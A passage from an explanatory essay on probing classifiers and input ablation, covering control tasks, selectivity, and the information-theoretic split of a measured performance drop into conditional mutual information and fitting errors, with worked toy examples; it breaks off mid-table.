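# Ablation as evidence that neural network features hold task information

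## Probes, ablation and the inference from a drop in performance

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network's internal numbers contain. A researcher takes the numbers that a network computes for its inputs, trains a small separate model to predict a property of each input from them, and counts how often the prediction is right. In input ablation, the researcher then withholds some of the numbers, trains the small model again, and measures how far its performance falls. Researchers often read a fall as evidence that the withheld numbers held information about the property. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) gives the usual rule that if performance drops drastically once a feature is gone, "the feature was important for learning". The idea comes from neuroscience, where early researchers inferred what brain regions do from the effects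 of damage to them.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, tentatively traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that probing flourished from 2016 to 2019. The method is still widely used.

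### Representations, feature sources and probes

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which it is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use this word in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to introduce part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.

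A language model such as BERT processes a sentence in layers. Each layer outputs a vector of several hundred numbers for each word, called the word's representation at that layer. Because the network mixes in information from neighbouring words, "love" gets a different vector in each of the two sentences. Older word vectors assign one fixed vector to each word in the vocabulary, so both uses of "love" get the same vector.

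The numbers in a representation are unlabelled, so to find out whether they distinguish nouns from other parts of speech, a researcher trains a probe, a supervised model that takes the vector as input and outputs a probability for each tag. The network stays fixed during this training. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each tag and converts the results into probabilities. The probe is trained on sentences in which people have already tagged every word. The researcher then scores it on held-out sentences, which were not used in training, because a probe could do well on its training sentences just by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a linear probe on about 40,000 English sentences with 45 possible tags, using vectors from the first layer of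 ELMo, an earlier language model. It tagged 97.2% of held-out words correctly.

A probe can take its input from several feature sources at once, such as two layers of a network, or a network's representation and word frequencies that a researcher has counted by hand. Below, A stands for the source under test, B for the sources that the probe keeps, and Y for the label, such as noun or verb.

### How an input ablation works

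1. Run every sentence through the network and store A and B for each word, together with the tag Y that a person gave it. Set some of the sentences aside.
2. Train the full probe on A and B, joined end to end into one long vector.
3. Train the reduced probe on B alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, put zeros where A would have been, so that both probes have the same shape. They note that any other constant would do, and so would a probe that takes only B.
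4. Score both probes on the sentences set aside and subtract. The drop is the full probe's performance minus the reduced probe's.

Hewitt gives a hypothetical example in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* that shows why B stays in both probes. A sentence contains "record" as both a noun and a verb. B is a fixed word vector, so the probe on B alone gives both occurrences the more common tag and labels 75% of the sentence correctly. A encodes a tag only where a word does not have its usual one. A probe on both sources gets everything right. Removing A therefore lowers accuracy by 25 points, all of them on the ambiguous words that make the task interesting. A researcher who probed A only by itself would see 25% accuracy, 50 points below B, and conclude that A contains very little information about parts of speech.

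How much performance drops when a feature is removed depends heavily on which features remain. *Extracting domain-specific terms using contextual word embeddings* (2025) describes a system that identifies technical vocabulary using a network's word vectors and two groups of hand-built features, one statistical and one linguistic. Performance is measured by F1, which penalises both missed terms and false alarms. In biomechanics texts, removing the statistical features lowered F1 by 11.70% and removing the linguistic ones lowered it by 18.30%. Removing both lowered it by 34.34%, more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each group can probably substitute in part for the other, so removing only one understates how much it contributes.

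### Measuring the drop in bits

Accuracy measures how often a probe is right but ignores how confident it was. Much of the theory of probing therefore uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. An invented corpus can illustrate the quantities. It has two words to tag, "love" and "music", which occur equally often. "Music" is always a noun, and "love" is a noun half of the time and a verb the other half, so three quarters of the tags are nouns.

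Entropy is the average uncertainty about Y before anyone has looked at any features:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits

Conditional entropy, H(Y|B), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows B. Let B be the identity of the word. "Music" leaves no uncertainty and "love" leaves one full bit, so H(Y|B) is 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the difference, the number of bits of uncertainty that knowing B takes away:

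I(Y;B) = H(Y) − H(Y|B) ≈ 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits

Now let A be a feature of the context that marks whether the sentence calls for a noun or a verb at that point. A settles the tag completely, so I(Y;A) is the whole 0.81 bits. Someone who already knows the word gains less than that from A, because the word had removed some of the uncertainty beforehand. Conditional mutual information measures this further gain:

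I(Y;A|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|A,B) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits

All of these formulas use the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a real corpus. What a researcher has is the probe's predicted probabilities, written q. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y) over the held-out words, where y is the correct tag. It is the number of bits per word that the probe's predictions need to encode the true labels, and lower is better. As Pimentel and colleagues derive, it splits into two parts:

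cross-entropy of the full probe = H(Y|A,B) + fitting error

The fitting error is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The same split holds for the reduced probe, with H(Y|B) in place of H(Y|A,B).

Measured this way, the drop is the rise in cross-entropy from removing A. Suppose the reduced probe fits perfectly, with even odds on "love" and certainty on "music", for an average cross-entropy of 0.5 bits. Suppose the full probe is certain of the correct tag for "music" but puts only 90% on the correct tag for "love". Its cross-entropy is 0.15 bits for each "love", or 0.08 on average over the corpus. The measured drop is therefore 0.42 bits, although A adds 0.5. A badly fitted reduced probe would instead overstate what A adds.

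### The argument and its premises

Written out, the inference from a drop has three premises:

1. Each probe's performance reflects the information available to it.
2. The two probes differ only in whether they have A.
3. The measured difference is not noise.

Therefore A held information about Y.

Each premise can fail separately. A probe's score depends on how its training went as well as on what was in the input. Removing A can also change the probe's size or which training setting works best. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, guard against this by fitting a new model and repeating the same search over settings for every set of features they remove. The drop is also noisy, because another random sample of words would give a slightly different one. *Beyond Decodability* repeats the runs for two of its networks with ten further random seeds, and the 95% confidence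 intervals for the differences are less than 0.002 wide, on a scale where 1 means that the features explain nothing. Few ablation studies report such a check in this much detail, and without one, a drop of half a point is hard to interpret.

Since none of the premises is ever certain, the conclusion does not follow with certainty either, and it makes more sense to ask how strong the evidence is. A drop supports the conclusion to the extent that it is more probable if A is informative than if A is not. In odds:

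odds after the drop = odds before × P(drop if A is informative) / P(drop if A is not informative)

Say that a drop of a given size would turn up in 80% of experiments with an informative A and in 20% of those with a useless one. The ratio is 4, and a researcher who began at even odds should end at 80%. If sloppy training makes the same drop turn up in 60% of the experiments with a useless A, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the researcher should end at about 57%. The drop itself has not changed at all. (These percentages are invented; in practice people rarely know them, though they can often tell which way a flaw in the design moves them.)

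Raw probe scores raise the same problem. In earlier work, probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's internal activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on short strings from the text of the conversations and got 92% to 98%. Probes would therefore be expected to score highly whether or not the network had inferred anything about its users, so their scores are weak evidence that it had. Garg argues that the conversations, which were role-played to reveal these attributes, cannot show whether the network had inferred them.

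### Three claims that a drop is used to support

"A held information about Y" is ambiguous, and papers draw at least three different conclusions from a drop.

- Association: A and Y go together, so that someone who knew only A could guess Y better than someone who knew nothing. In symbols, I(Y;A) > 0.
- Addition: A improves the guess of someone who already has B. In symbols, I(Y;A|B) > 0.
- Use: the network itself relies on A when it computes its output.

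A drop in performance bears most directly on addition, because the reduced probe keeps B. *TriLens* (2026) draws this kind of conclusion about a detector for false statements by language models, which uses features from three locations inside each layer. Adding either of two locations to the third improved the detector in all 12 test settings, and using all three improved it further. The paper takes this as a sign of "complementary predictive evidence".

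A feature can be associated with the tag without adding information beyond the word itself. If A in the toy corpus were just a second copy of the word's identity, it would carry 0.31 bits about the tag, but removing it would not lower performance. A feature can also add information without being associated with the tag on its own. Suppose that one word is usually a noun and another is usually a verb, that the two are equally common and equally regular, and that A records only whether a word has its usual tag this time. A alone does not help predict whether the tag is noun or verb, but A and the word together determine it. So a real drop in performance does not show that A would predict anything by itself, and A may still carry information about the tag even if removing it causes no drop.

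An input ablation does not show whether the network itself uses the information in the removed features. Belinkov points out that researchers train the network and the probe separately, and that the network's own task plays no part in the probe's score. Researchers who ablate features often acknowledge this limit. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), for example, reports removing one layer's features at a time from a classifier and describes this as a test of redundancy among features, not of causal necessity. Hewitt argues that use need not matter. People adapt networks to many purposes and may never look at the original outputs, so it is worth knowing what someone *could* extract from a representation. That seems right for a network that people will use to build other systems, but it does little to explain why a particular network gave the answer it did.

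Testing whether a network uses information requires a different kind of ablation, though the names are similar. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes the common version, in which researchers delete the direction a probe has found from the network's activations, let the network continue running, and measure the change in the network's own accuracy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses "input ablation" to mean deleting words from a language model's input text and checking whether its answer changes. Both procedures interfere with the network's computation, whereas removing A from a probe's input does not, because the network has already finished computing when the probe is applied.

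The published dispute over probing began with the premise that a probe's performance reflects the information available to it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score is due to the representation or the probe, and Pimentel and colleagues (2020) responded by treating probing as estimating mutual information. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) then compared the control experiments the two papers had proposed.

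## Hewitt and Liang on whether a score reflects the representation or the probe

Training a classifier to label a camera's photographs does not show that the camera has learned to classify images. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper, uses this comparison to explain why a probe's score should not be read as a fact about the representation. Suppose a representation is lossless, meaning that the whole sentence can be reconstructed from it. A sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can then learn any task from the representation that it could have learned from the sentence. The linear probe's score of 97.2% on ELMo might owe much to the 40,000 human-labelled sentences it was trained on.

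The post illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The network computes only two symbols, and neither separates R from S, so a probe that receives only the symbols can't separate them. But real representations are long vectors that usually also contain information about which word is being represented. A probe that can use this information can memorise from the training labels that one word is usually an R and another usually an S. It will then distinguish R from S on new sentences, although the network never computed that distinction.

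### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how well a probe can score by memorising words. Their method distinguishes word types from word tokens. "Love" is one type, and each occurrence of it in a corpus is a token. To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher draws a random tag for each type and gives it to all of that type's tokens, whatever the context. "Love" might become a preposition everywhere, and "music" a past-tense verb. Hewitt and Liang draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real corpus, so that the control task has a similar mix of labels to the real one. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags, and scores it on held-out sentences.

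They call this task's two properties randomness and structure. Randomness means that each word type's tag is drawn independently of the others, so no network can have learned the tags in advance. Structure means that the tag depends only on the word type, so a probe can apply the tags it memorised in training when the same words appear in held-out sentences. The best possible score is therefore the share of held-out tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

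*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in language models, shuffles the labels across individual examples before training its probe, so its random-label control has no structure. The probe's accuracy is 0.4875, about what guessing would give. This is reassuring about the evaluation, since a leak of test labels into training would probably have raised the accuracy. But it doesn't measure how well the probe can memorise words, because there was nothing to memorise that would carry over to new examples.

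Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang want a probe to score high on the first and low on the second.

### The experiments on ELMo

They use the Penn Treebank, English text that linguists have annotated by hand, and mainly study representations from ELMo's first layer. They compare linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that pass the vector through one or more hidden layers before computing the tags. With 1,024 numbers per word and 45 tags, the linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million.

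| Probe | Setting | Real tags (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 0.4 dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.4 dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

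The default MLP probe beats the default linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP is therefore far better at attaching arbitrary labels to words, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real tags may come from that. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since it scores 71.2% on labels that mean nothing. But a control score measures what a probe *can* memorise, which doesn't establish that the probe tagged "love" correctly by memorising it. Low selectivity is therefore best read as leaving open whether the score on real tags reflects the representation or the probe.

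Dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it made the tagging MLPs slightly less selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made them much more selective and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Training on about a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn parts of speech than to memorise a vocabulary.

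In a second, harder task, dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's running text gives 16.7, but in its results table that figure belongs to the bilinear probe with dropout.) The one-layer MLP scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the MLP's control accuracy to 84.3% and its real accuracy to 90.5%, which raised its selectivity to 6.2. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher may reasonably choose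 an MLP for this task despite its low selectivity.

They then hold the probe fixed and change the representation. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which might mean that the first layer represents them better. The comparison below also includes Proj0, an untrained network with random weights that mixes ELMo's context-free word vectors. All scores are for the linear probe, and the control column is the difference between the other two.

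| Representation | Real tags (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's first layer beats its second by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on random ones. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily recover the word's identity from it. Because word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, this could account for the first layer's entire lead. The same reasoning suggests that training may have taught the second layer something about parts of speech, even though an MLP scores 97.0% on that layer and 97.1% on the untrained network. The MLP is less able to memorise words from the second layer (selectivity is 8.8, against 1.6 for the untrained network), so it probably gets its accuracy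 there from something else in the vector.

In earlier experiments that Hewitt and Liang cite, Zhang and Bowman also found word identities easiest to recover from untrained networks. None of this shows that the second layer represents parts of speech better than the first. According to the blog post, the result "merely reopens the question".

### Running the control task under ablation

An input ablation also compares two inputs with one kind of probe, so it has the same problem. Using the same probe family in both runs helps. If a probe could memorise words equally well from A and B together and from B alone, this would raise both scores by about the same amount and mostly cancel out in the subtraction.

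The effect of memorising does not cancel if A is where the probe can most easily extract word identity. Suppose A is an early layer and B is a late one. B may still determine the word, but in a form that a linear probe reads badly. Removing A then makes memorising harder, and accuracy falls. A is still associated with the tag, because word identity carries information about part of speech (0.31 bits in the toy corpus of "love" and "music"). But A adds no information about the tag to B if B determines the word and A holds nothing about the tag beyond the word's identity. In that case I(Y;A|B) is zero, and the drop in accuracy measures how much easier A makes it for the probe to predict the tag.

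A researcher can check for this by running the control task under the same ablation. This requires four probes, one for each combination of full or reduced representation and real or random tags. Each word type keeps the same random tag in both control runs. The following numbers are invented to illustrate two possible outcomes.

| | Full probe (%) | Reduced probe (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, real tags | 97 | 94 | 3 |
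| Case 1, control | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Case 2, real tags | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| Case 2, control | 75 | 74 | 1 |

The drop on the real tags is 3 points in both cases. In case 1, removing A also reduces the probe's ability to attach random labels to words by a fifth. We might then expect a drop of about 3 points on the real tags even if A only made words easier to identify, so the drop is weak evidence that A contains anything more. In case 2, the probe learns the random labels almost as well without A, so that explanation is much less likely.

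The two drops are also related to selectivity by simple arithmetic:

selectivity of full probe − selectivity of reduced probe = drop on real task − drop on control task

In case 1 selectivity rises from 22 to 34 when A is removed, and in case 2 it falls from 22 to 20. The right-hand side can't be read as a corrected drop, because in case 1 it is −12 points and A can't hold a negative amount of information. In the control task a probe can use only word identity, whereas on real tags it can often use context instead, so a one-point drop in control accuracy isn't equivalent to a one-point drop in accuracy on real tags.

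Training a probe on fewer numbers can greatly reduce its control accuracy while barely changing its task accuracy. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a linear probe on all 9,984 numbers that BERT's layers compute for a word, ranked the numbers by the weights the probe gave them, and trained a new probe on the top 400. Tagging accuracy fell from 96.04% to 95.86%. Selectivity rose from 14.45 to 31.68, so control accuracy must have fallen from about 81.6% to 64.2%. In the other three networks they tested, tagging accuracy changed by less than half a point and control accuracy fell by between 8 and 19 points.

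Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that probes on the selected neurons memorise less. It also means that a large drop in accuracy on the control task need not come with any drop on the real one. Their ablation kept the neurons most useful for tagging, so it was bound to have little effect on tagging accuracy. It also left a probe with about a twenty-fifth as many weights, and some of the fall in control accuracy surely comes from the smaller probe rather than from losing anything the removed neurons contained. Setting those neurons to zero instead of removing them would not solve this problem, because a weight that multiplies a zero can't store anything.

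### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controlled baselines, but they reject much of Hewitt and Liang's control task. They propose replacing it with a control function, which removes information from the representation without changing the labels. They first object that the control task removes ambiguity from language, since every occurrence of "love" gets the same tag. They argue that this, together with the random choice of tags, makes the task rather trivial and nothing like natural language.

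How trivial it is can be seen from a solution with no learned parameters at all: return the tag that the word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test tokens whose word is new) × (error rate of always guessing the most common tag)

If 3% of the test tokens were new words and the most common tag were right for 15% of them, look-up would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%. The ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so a researcher who picks probes for selectivity picks probes that memorise badly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people also have to memorise words to know a language.

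The look-up argument is correct about the task but seems to me to miss what a probe has to do. A look-up table receives the word, whereas a probe receives a vector and has to work out the word from it before it can use a memorised label. A look-up table would get the same score in every row of Hewitt and Liang's tagging results, yet control accuracy in those rows ranges from 64.0% to 94.1%. It varies with the probe and, as the comparison of layers showed, with the representation. So the control score measures how easily a given probe can recover and use word identity from a given vector, and that is what one wants to know when removing A might have made word identity easier or harder to recover.

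The objection about ambiguity is harder to answer. The control task deliberately removes ambiguity so that the probe can use nothing in the sentence except the word. But this also makes accuracy points on the control task and the real task incomparable, so selectivity doesn't measure an amount of anything. The control also doesn't detect other ways a probe might learn the task for itself. For example, a probe could learn to combine two clues from the context that the network keeps separate, and no test of memory for single words would reveal this.

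Hewitt and Liang look for probes that stay accurate but lose their ability to memorise, rather than maximising selectivity alone. Their rank-10 linear probe gains 7 points of selectivity and loses 0.2 points of accuracy. Someone who wants to measure the total information in a representation has little reason to accept even that loss. Pimentel and colleagues want to measure that total, and they call the question of whether the representation encodes a property or the probe learned it a "false dichotomy". In their view, if any probe can learn the task from the vectors, the information was there.

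The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. The linear probe correctly tags "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a singular proper noun, while the MLP tends to tag it as plural. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP is expressive enough to detect plurality and properness separately and combine them, which would make it less faithful to the network. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so they should mislead less often. Neither group tests its explanation. On the comparison between ELMo's second layer and the untrained network, Pimentel and colleagues say that a difference found only by a linear probe shows at most that the information is more accessible in ELMo. Hewitt and Liang could accept that, since their method measures accessibility, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves urge future work to define ease of extraction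 rigorously.

### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks widely, though often in a looser form. Barez and colleagues define a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring one label per word type. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) keeps the original definition. If the control has no repeating structure, the probe will score at chance on it however well it memorises, so selectivity only measures how far the real score is above chance.

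The control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026) may not test the probe's capacity to memorise. The paper probes vision-language models, which answer questions about images, for the letter of the correct answer, and its control gives each question a fixed random letter from A to D. Selectivity is above 25% at one position in the model and below 10% at another, and the paper presents the higher figure as evidence that the probe's capacity isn't responsible. But it splits the data five ways into training and test parts, and if each question appears in only one part, memorising its letter doesn't help with any other question. Jiang shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a control probe can use only how common each label is at each position. On a parity task the control probes score between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real ones score at least 99.97%. This rules out position as an explanation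 for the real score, which is a narrower claim than the one in *Cosine Misleads* but better supported.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses Hewitt and Liang's control as a pass-or-fail check for MLP probes. Many of these probes fitted their training data but scored under 10% on test data, and test scores alone are enough to detect that kind of memorising. The control is meant to detect memorising that still helps a probe on test sentences because they contain words it saw in training.

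Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, stay close to the original design. They build a word-type control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and probe seven language models with a 50-unit MLP. Selectivity is positive at every layer in all the languages except Igbo, which is poorly represented in the models' training data. Selectivity starts low, rises through the middle layers and levels off in the deeper ones. They interpret the rise as parts of speech becoming better encoded. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest another contribution, because selectivity also rises if deeper layers make word identity harder to recover. Reporting control accuracy for each layer would distinguish the two. A control that labels words doesn't apply to classifying whole news articles by topic, and it is unclear how to extend it to names that span several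 words, so Aduah and Meyer compare against untrained networks for those tasks.

Other studies try to prevent probes from relying on word identity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the letters inside words, argues that control tasks don't apply to its setting. It keeps all test words out of the training data, so memorising words can't help the probe. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) subtract each word's context-free vector from its later representations to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. Their control is a probe that predicts how similar two words are in an older set of word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. Across 32 models, the control probe's score correlated strongly with how well the models handled one kind of grammatical test, although the probe had learned nothing about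 grammar. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore cautious about the one grammatical phenomenon for which their real probes showed a significant correlation.

The most careful recent adaptation is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas copy the model's internal state at one point in the chain into a second run, in which the model has to answer at once, and record whether the answer is now correct. A linear probe then predicts from a state whether copying it will produce a correct answer. The probe could do well just by recovering how far along the chain a state is, because states from earlier in the chain produce correct answers more often.

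They use two controls. The origin control gives all states at a position one fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang do with word types. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position, so that every position keeps its true success rate and nothing else about a state predicts its label. They score by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. These are the averages over 25 reasoning tasks:

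| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Selectivity is therefore 0.221 and 0.284 for LLaMA, and 0.197 and 0.263 for Qwen. One of the 50 probes, for causal judgement questions on Qwen, scores 0.524 on the real labels, slightly below its origin control. All 50 score above the within-position control, so position alone does not explain their scores.

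The within-position control could also address the complaint about ambiguity. For tagging, a researcher could shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word. "Love" would remain a noun half of the time and a verb the other half, but the context would no longer predict which. A probe could then do no better than learn each word's usual tag. If removing A lowered accuracy by 3 points on both the real and the shuffled tags, easier access to word identity would be enough to explain the drop. If accuracy fell only on the real tags, the most likely explanation would be that A gives the probe information about context that B does not.

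## Pimentel et al. on the drop as an estimate of information

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the mutual information I(Y;R) is the natural measure of the total information a representation R contains about a label Y, and that training a probe in effect estimates it. On this view, limiting the probe's capacity, as Hewitt and Liang do, only makes the estimate worse.

### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

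Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|R). Counting the tags in a corpus gives a good estimate of H(Y), which is the same for every representation. Nobody can count H(Y|R) in this way, because the same vector of several hundred numbers almost never occurs twice. But a probe's cross-entropy equals H(Y|R) plus the fitting error, and the fitting error is never negative. So the cross-entropy can't be lower than H(Y|R), and

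I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

In the English corpus that Pimentel and colleagues use, H(Y) is 3.61 bits per word, and their best probe on BERT's vectors has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about parts of speech, or 94% of what there is to know. Suppose a weaker probe on the same vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits. It would show that they contain at least 3.21 bits, which is true but less informative. (The bound concerns the average over new text. A probe can score better than this on its training sentences, and a small test set adds noise.)

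Apart from that noise, a probe's estimate can't exceed the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is. For the same reason, they reject the choice between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task. In their terms, learning the task means bringing the predicted probabilities closer to the true probabilities of each tag given the vector, which don't depend on the probe. A probe with a million weights can memorise that "music" is a noun, but it can use this on a new sentence only if the vector there identifies the word as "music".

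Researchers still disagree about how to choose a probe, despite Pimentel et al.'s argument. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some favor minimal probes, because their success is easier to attribute to the representation, while others favor the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation.

### Control functions and gain

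The word alone determines most tags, so the 3.38 bits in BERT's vectors are little evidence of what BERT does with context. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the representation with the output of a control function, c, which removes some of the representation's information. Their control function recovers the word from its contextual vector and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, which discards all information about the rest of the sentence.

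Applying a function to R can remove information about Y but can't add any:

I(Y;R) ≥ I(Y;c(R))

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has R can work out c(R) for themselves and so learns nothing new from it. The gain is the difference between the two sides:

gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues prove that the gain equals a conditional mutual information, I(Y;R|c(R)). The proof takes four steps:

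1. By definition, I(Y;R|c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R,c(R)).
2. Since R determines c(R), someone who knows both knows no more than someone who knows R. So H(Y|R,c(R)) = H(Y|R).
3. Substituting this into the first line gives I(Y;R|c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R).
4. Adding and subtracting H(Y) turns the right-hand side into [H(Y) − H(Y|R)] − [H(Y) − H(Y|c(R))], which is I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)), the gain.

An input ablation fits the same definition. Let R be the vector that joins A and B, and let c be the function that deletes A, so that c(A,B) = B. The gain is then I(Y;A,B|B). Given B, the only new part of the pair is A, so the gain equals I(Y;A|B), the information about Y that A adds to B.

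As Hewitt and colleagues point out, the experiments on gain train one probe on the contextual vector alone and another on the control vector alone. In an ablation, the full probe also receives B, in the same form as the reduced probe does. This makes no difference to the true information if the contextual vector determines the word. But it can make a large difference to a trained probe, because using a fixed word vector may be much easier than recovering the word from a contextual one.

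### What a measured drop consists of

Each probe's cross-entropy is the true remaining uncertainty, H(Y|B) or H(Y|A,B), plus a fitting error. Subtracting the full probe's cross-entropy from the reduced probe's gives

measured drop = [H(Y|B) − H(Y|A,B)] + fitting error of reduced probe − fitting error of full probe

The bracket is the definition of I(Y;A|B), so

measured drop = I(Y;A|B) + fitting error of reduced probe − fitting error of full probe

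Pimentel and colleagues derive the same expression for the gain. Zhu and Rudzicz restate it and note that both error terms are intractable because computing them would require the true probabilities.

The drop overstates what A adds if the reduced probe fits worse than the full one, perhaps because B contains the relevant information in a form the probe can't easily use, or because training stopped too early. It understates what A adds if the full probe fits worse, which can happen because more inputs give it more ways to overfit. Overfitting matters most when there are few labelled examples. If A adds nothing, the whole drop is a difference between two fitting errors.

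McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that cross-entropy is an upper bound on entropy, but the difference between two such bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. A drop therefore lacks the guarantee that comes with a single probe's score. For a single probe, the cross-entropy is subtracted from H(Y), which a researcher can estimate by counting labels. An ablation uses H(Y|B) instead of H(Y), and the reduced probe shows only that H(Y|B) is no higher than that probe's cross-entropy. To prove that A adds information, a researcher would have to show that no probe on B alone could match the full probe. Trying many good probes on B without matching it makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

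Stronger probes help because the data fix H(Y|B) and H(Y|A,B), so lowering a probe's cross-entropy on new text lowers its fitting error by the same amount. The drop can exceed I(Y;A|B) by at most the reduced probe's error and fall short of it by at most the full probe's error. If both errors are below 0.05 bits, the drop is within 0.05 bits of I(Y;A|B).

But improving only one of the probes can make the estimate worse. If both errors are 0.20 bits, they cancel and the drop is exactly right. If a researcher then tunes the full probe until its error is 0.05 bits and leaves the reduced probe alone, the drop becomes 0.15 bits too high. This is a real risk because the full probe is usually the one people care about. Pimentel and colleagues tune each probe separately to minimise its own cross-entropy, which is possible because the probes share no weights.

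### An example with three badly fitted probes

In the invented corpus of "love" and "music", B is the identity of the word and H(Y|B) is 0.5 bits. Suppose first that A is a second copy of the word's identity, so it adds no information. B encodes the word in such an awkward form that the reduced probe never learns to tell the two words apart. It gives every word a 75% chance of being a noun, so its cross-entropy is 0.81 bits. The full probe decodes the word from A and gives "love" a 50% chance of being a noun and "music" a 100% chance, so its cross-entropy is 0.5 bits. The measured drop is 0.31 bits, all of it from the reduced probe's fitting error.

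Now suppose A is the context feature that determines the tag, so I(Y;A|B) is 0.5 bits, and the reduced probe fits perfectly. If the full probe assigns 100% probability to the correct tag for "music" but only 60% to the correct tag for "love", its cross-entropy averages 0.37 bits. The measured drop is then 0.13 bits, about a quarter of the true value.

An overconfident full probe makes the estimate even worse. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the correct tag for four fifths of the occurrences of "love" and 1% for the rest. Each confident mistake has a loss of 6.64 bits, and the average cross-entropy over the corpus rises to 0.67 bits.

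| What A contains | True I(Y;A\|B) | Reduced probe's error | Full probe's error | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the word | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
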